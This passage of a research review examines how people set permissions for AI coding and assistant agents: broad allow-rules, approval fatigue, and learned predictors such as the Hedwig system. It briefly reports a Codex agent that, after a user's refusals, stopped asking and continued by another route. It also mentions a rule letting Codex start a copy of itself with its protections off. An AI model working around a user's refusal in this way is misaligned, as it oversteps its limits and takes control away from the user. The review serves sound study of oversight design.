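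Anthropic seems to mean 5% and 43% of all active users, in which case almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. If it means percentages of the users who had written rules, about half of them had written a very broad one. Anthropic also reports that broad rules were becoming more common, by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, and that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

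Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command starting with "python". One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. These users worked at an AI company, so ignorance of the risks probably doesn't fully explain the habit. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with constant approval requests, which delay even routine network calls and short scripts.

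Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", while many of these developers chose "allow". The two groups differ in skills and work, but the number of requests probably matters too. Answering 11 requests in a simulated day is bearable, but developers may get hundreds, and a broad rule removes more of them than a narrow one. Some of the broad rules may be harmless, for example if the agent works in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it.

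### Learning limits from past decisions

If people struggle to write good rules, software could infer the rules from what they have allowed and refused. People would then not have to predict future cases.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied 205 people in the United States who trained an imaginary assistant. Each time the assistant asked to share a piece of data with a tool, they could choose "always share", "share once", "refuse once" or "never share". Their choices depended heavily on the details. In travel tasks, for instance, participants chose "always share" in 43.9% of cases when the tool was a calendar, but in only 17.8% when it was a cloud drive, which held items such as passport scans.

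The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. One compares users with each other. It represents each user and each request as a list of numbers, learned from everyone's past choices, and calculates

score = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₙrₙ

where u is the user's list and r the request's. A high score means that people with similar histories tended to share this kind of data. The other part is a language model that reads the user's own past decisions, some personal details and the most confident predictions from the first part, and then decides whether to share.

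The predictor agreed with users 85.1% of the time. Always sharing would have agreed with them 69% of the time, since users allowed sharing in 69% of the test data. The predictor wrongly shared data in 15.2% of the cases users had refused, which is too often for data such as passport scans. The researchers could raise accuracy to 94.4% by accepting only confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the predictor would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong and leave 741 to the user.

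Even these figures probably overstate how well the predictor works, because the researchers tested it only on "always" and "never" decisions. When the task required the data, more than half of participants' choices applied to one occasion only. Like the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment, these choices left later cases undecided, and they may well be harder to predict.

The predictor was also least useful for some of the most sensitive data. It was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it usually refused to share data that the user would have shared. Refusing is the safer mistake, but a travel assistant that can't use a card can book very little. Accuracy was 49% for one user whose choices varied widely between areas of life.

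Software that learns from users' data-sharing choices will learn to overshare, because even a perfect predictor would still copy its user's mistakes. When participants wrongly thought that a task required a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they correctly judged that the task didn't require it, they shared it 38% of the time.

### An agent that adjusts how often it asks

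*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to a coding agent. It keeps firm limits separate from learned ones. If a developer writes "never write to files under config/prod/", the software shows how it has interpreted the rule, then enforces it regardless of what the developer approves later.

For other actions, a statistical model estimates how acceptable each action is, from 0 to 1, using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary, and those below 0.20 led to a request for approval. Five approvals for one file make later requests about it less likely, and three refusals make them more likely. Developers can inspect what Hedwig has learned and revoke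 part of it.

The researchers tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes to files, using the invented histories of a cautious developer and a permissive one. A language model acting as judge decided that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four, plus two others. Claude Code, which had the cautious developer's wishes in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four, although the file included an explicit instruction to ask about the kind of change it missed. For the permissive developer, Hedwig made four requests that the judge rated unnecessary, and Claude Code made none.

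This was one run without any real users, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how well. Hedwig also doesn't take into account whether a change can be undone. If the developer has approved edits to a file five times, another edit may be safe, but those approvals are weak evidence about an irreversible action.

Brigham and colleagues compared six ways of involving users in permission decisions, across three scenarios and with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from an AI could reduce the mental effort. No design worked best everywhere, and they concluded that designers have to allow for fatigue. One of the six designs turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary, a rule that suited the original case could be wrong for a later one.

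### What an approval is evidence of

All these systems rely on past decisions to show what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may instead reflect fatigue, habit or a deadline. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Software that learned from these approvals could wrongly treat them as signs of trust.

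The study can't show how many approvals are careless. The researchers relied on self-reports from volunteers they found through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong feelings about agents may have been more likely to take part. But even a modest share of careless approvals would matter if software turned each one into permission for later actions.

Hedwig shows how this could happen. If a developer has approved at least 90% of past actions, it infers that the developer wants fewer requests. Claude Code's overall approval rate is 97%, so a typical user would meet that threshold, whether or not they read the requests.

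The error could also persist, because once the software starts allowing an action without asking, the user gets no more requests to refuse. Someone would correct it only after reading the summaries or noticing the damage.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking but continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. "No" might have meant "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all", and the click alone doesn't show which. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify which they mean.

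Yan suggests that software could use past decisions to propose rules, without treating those decisions as consent. After a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. The user would then confirm or reject the rule. This might suit the 56.1% of practitioners in the survey who wanted finer control over what agents can do, and they would not have to think of the rule themselves.

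Nobody has tested whether people would read a proposed rule more carefully than an ordinary request. A tired user could accept either without thinking, and a bad rule does more damage than a bad approval because it applies to every later case. It would therefore be safer to propose only narrow rules, and only for actions the user can undo.
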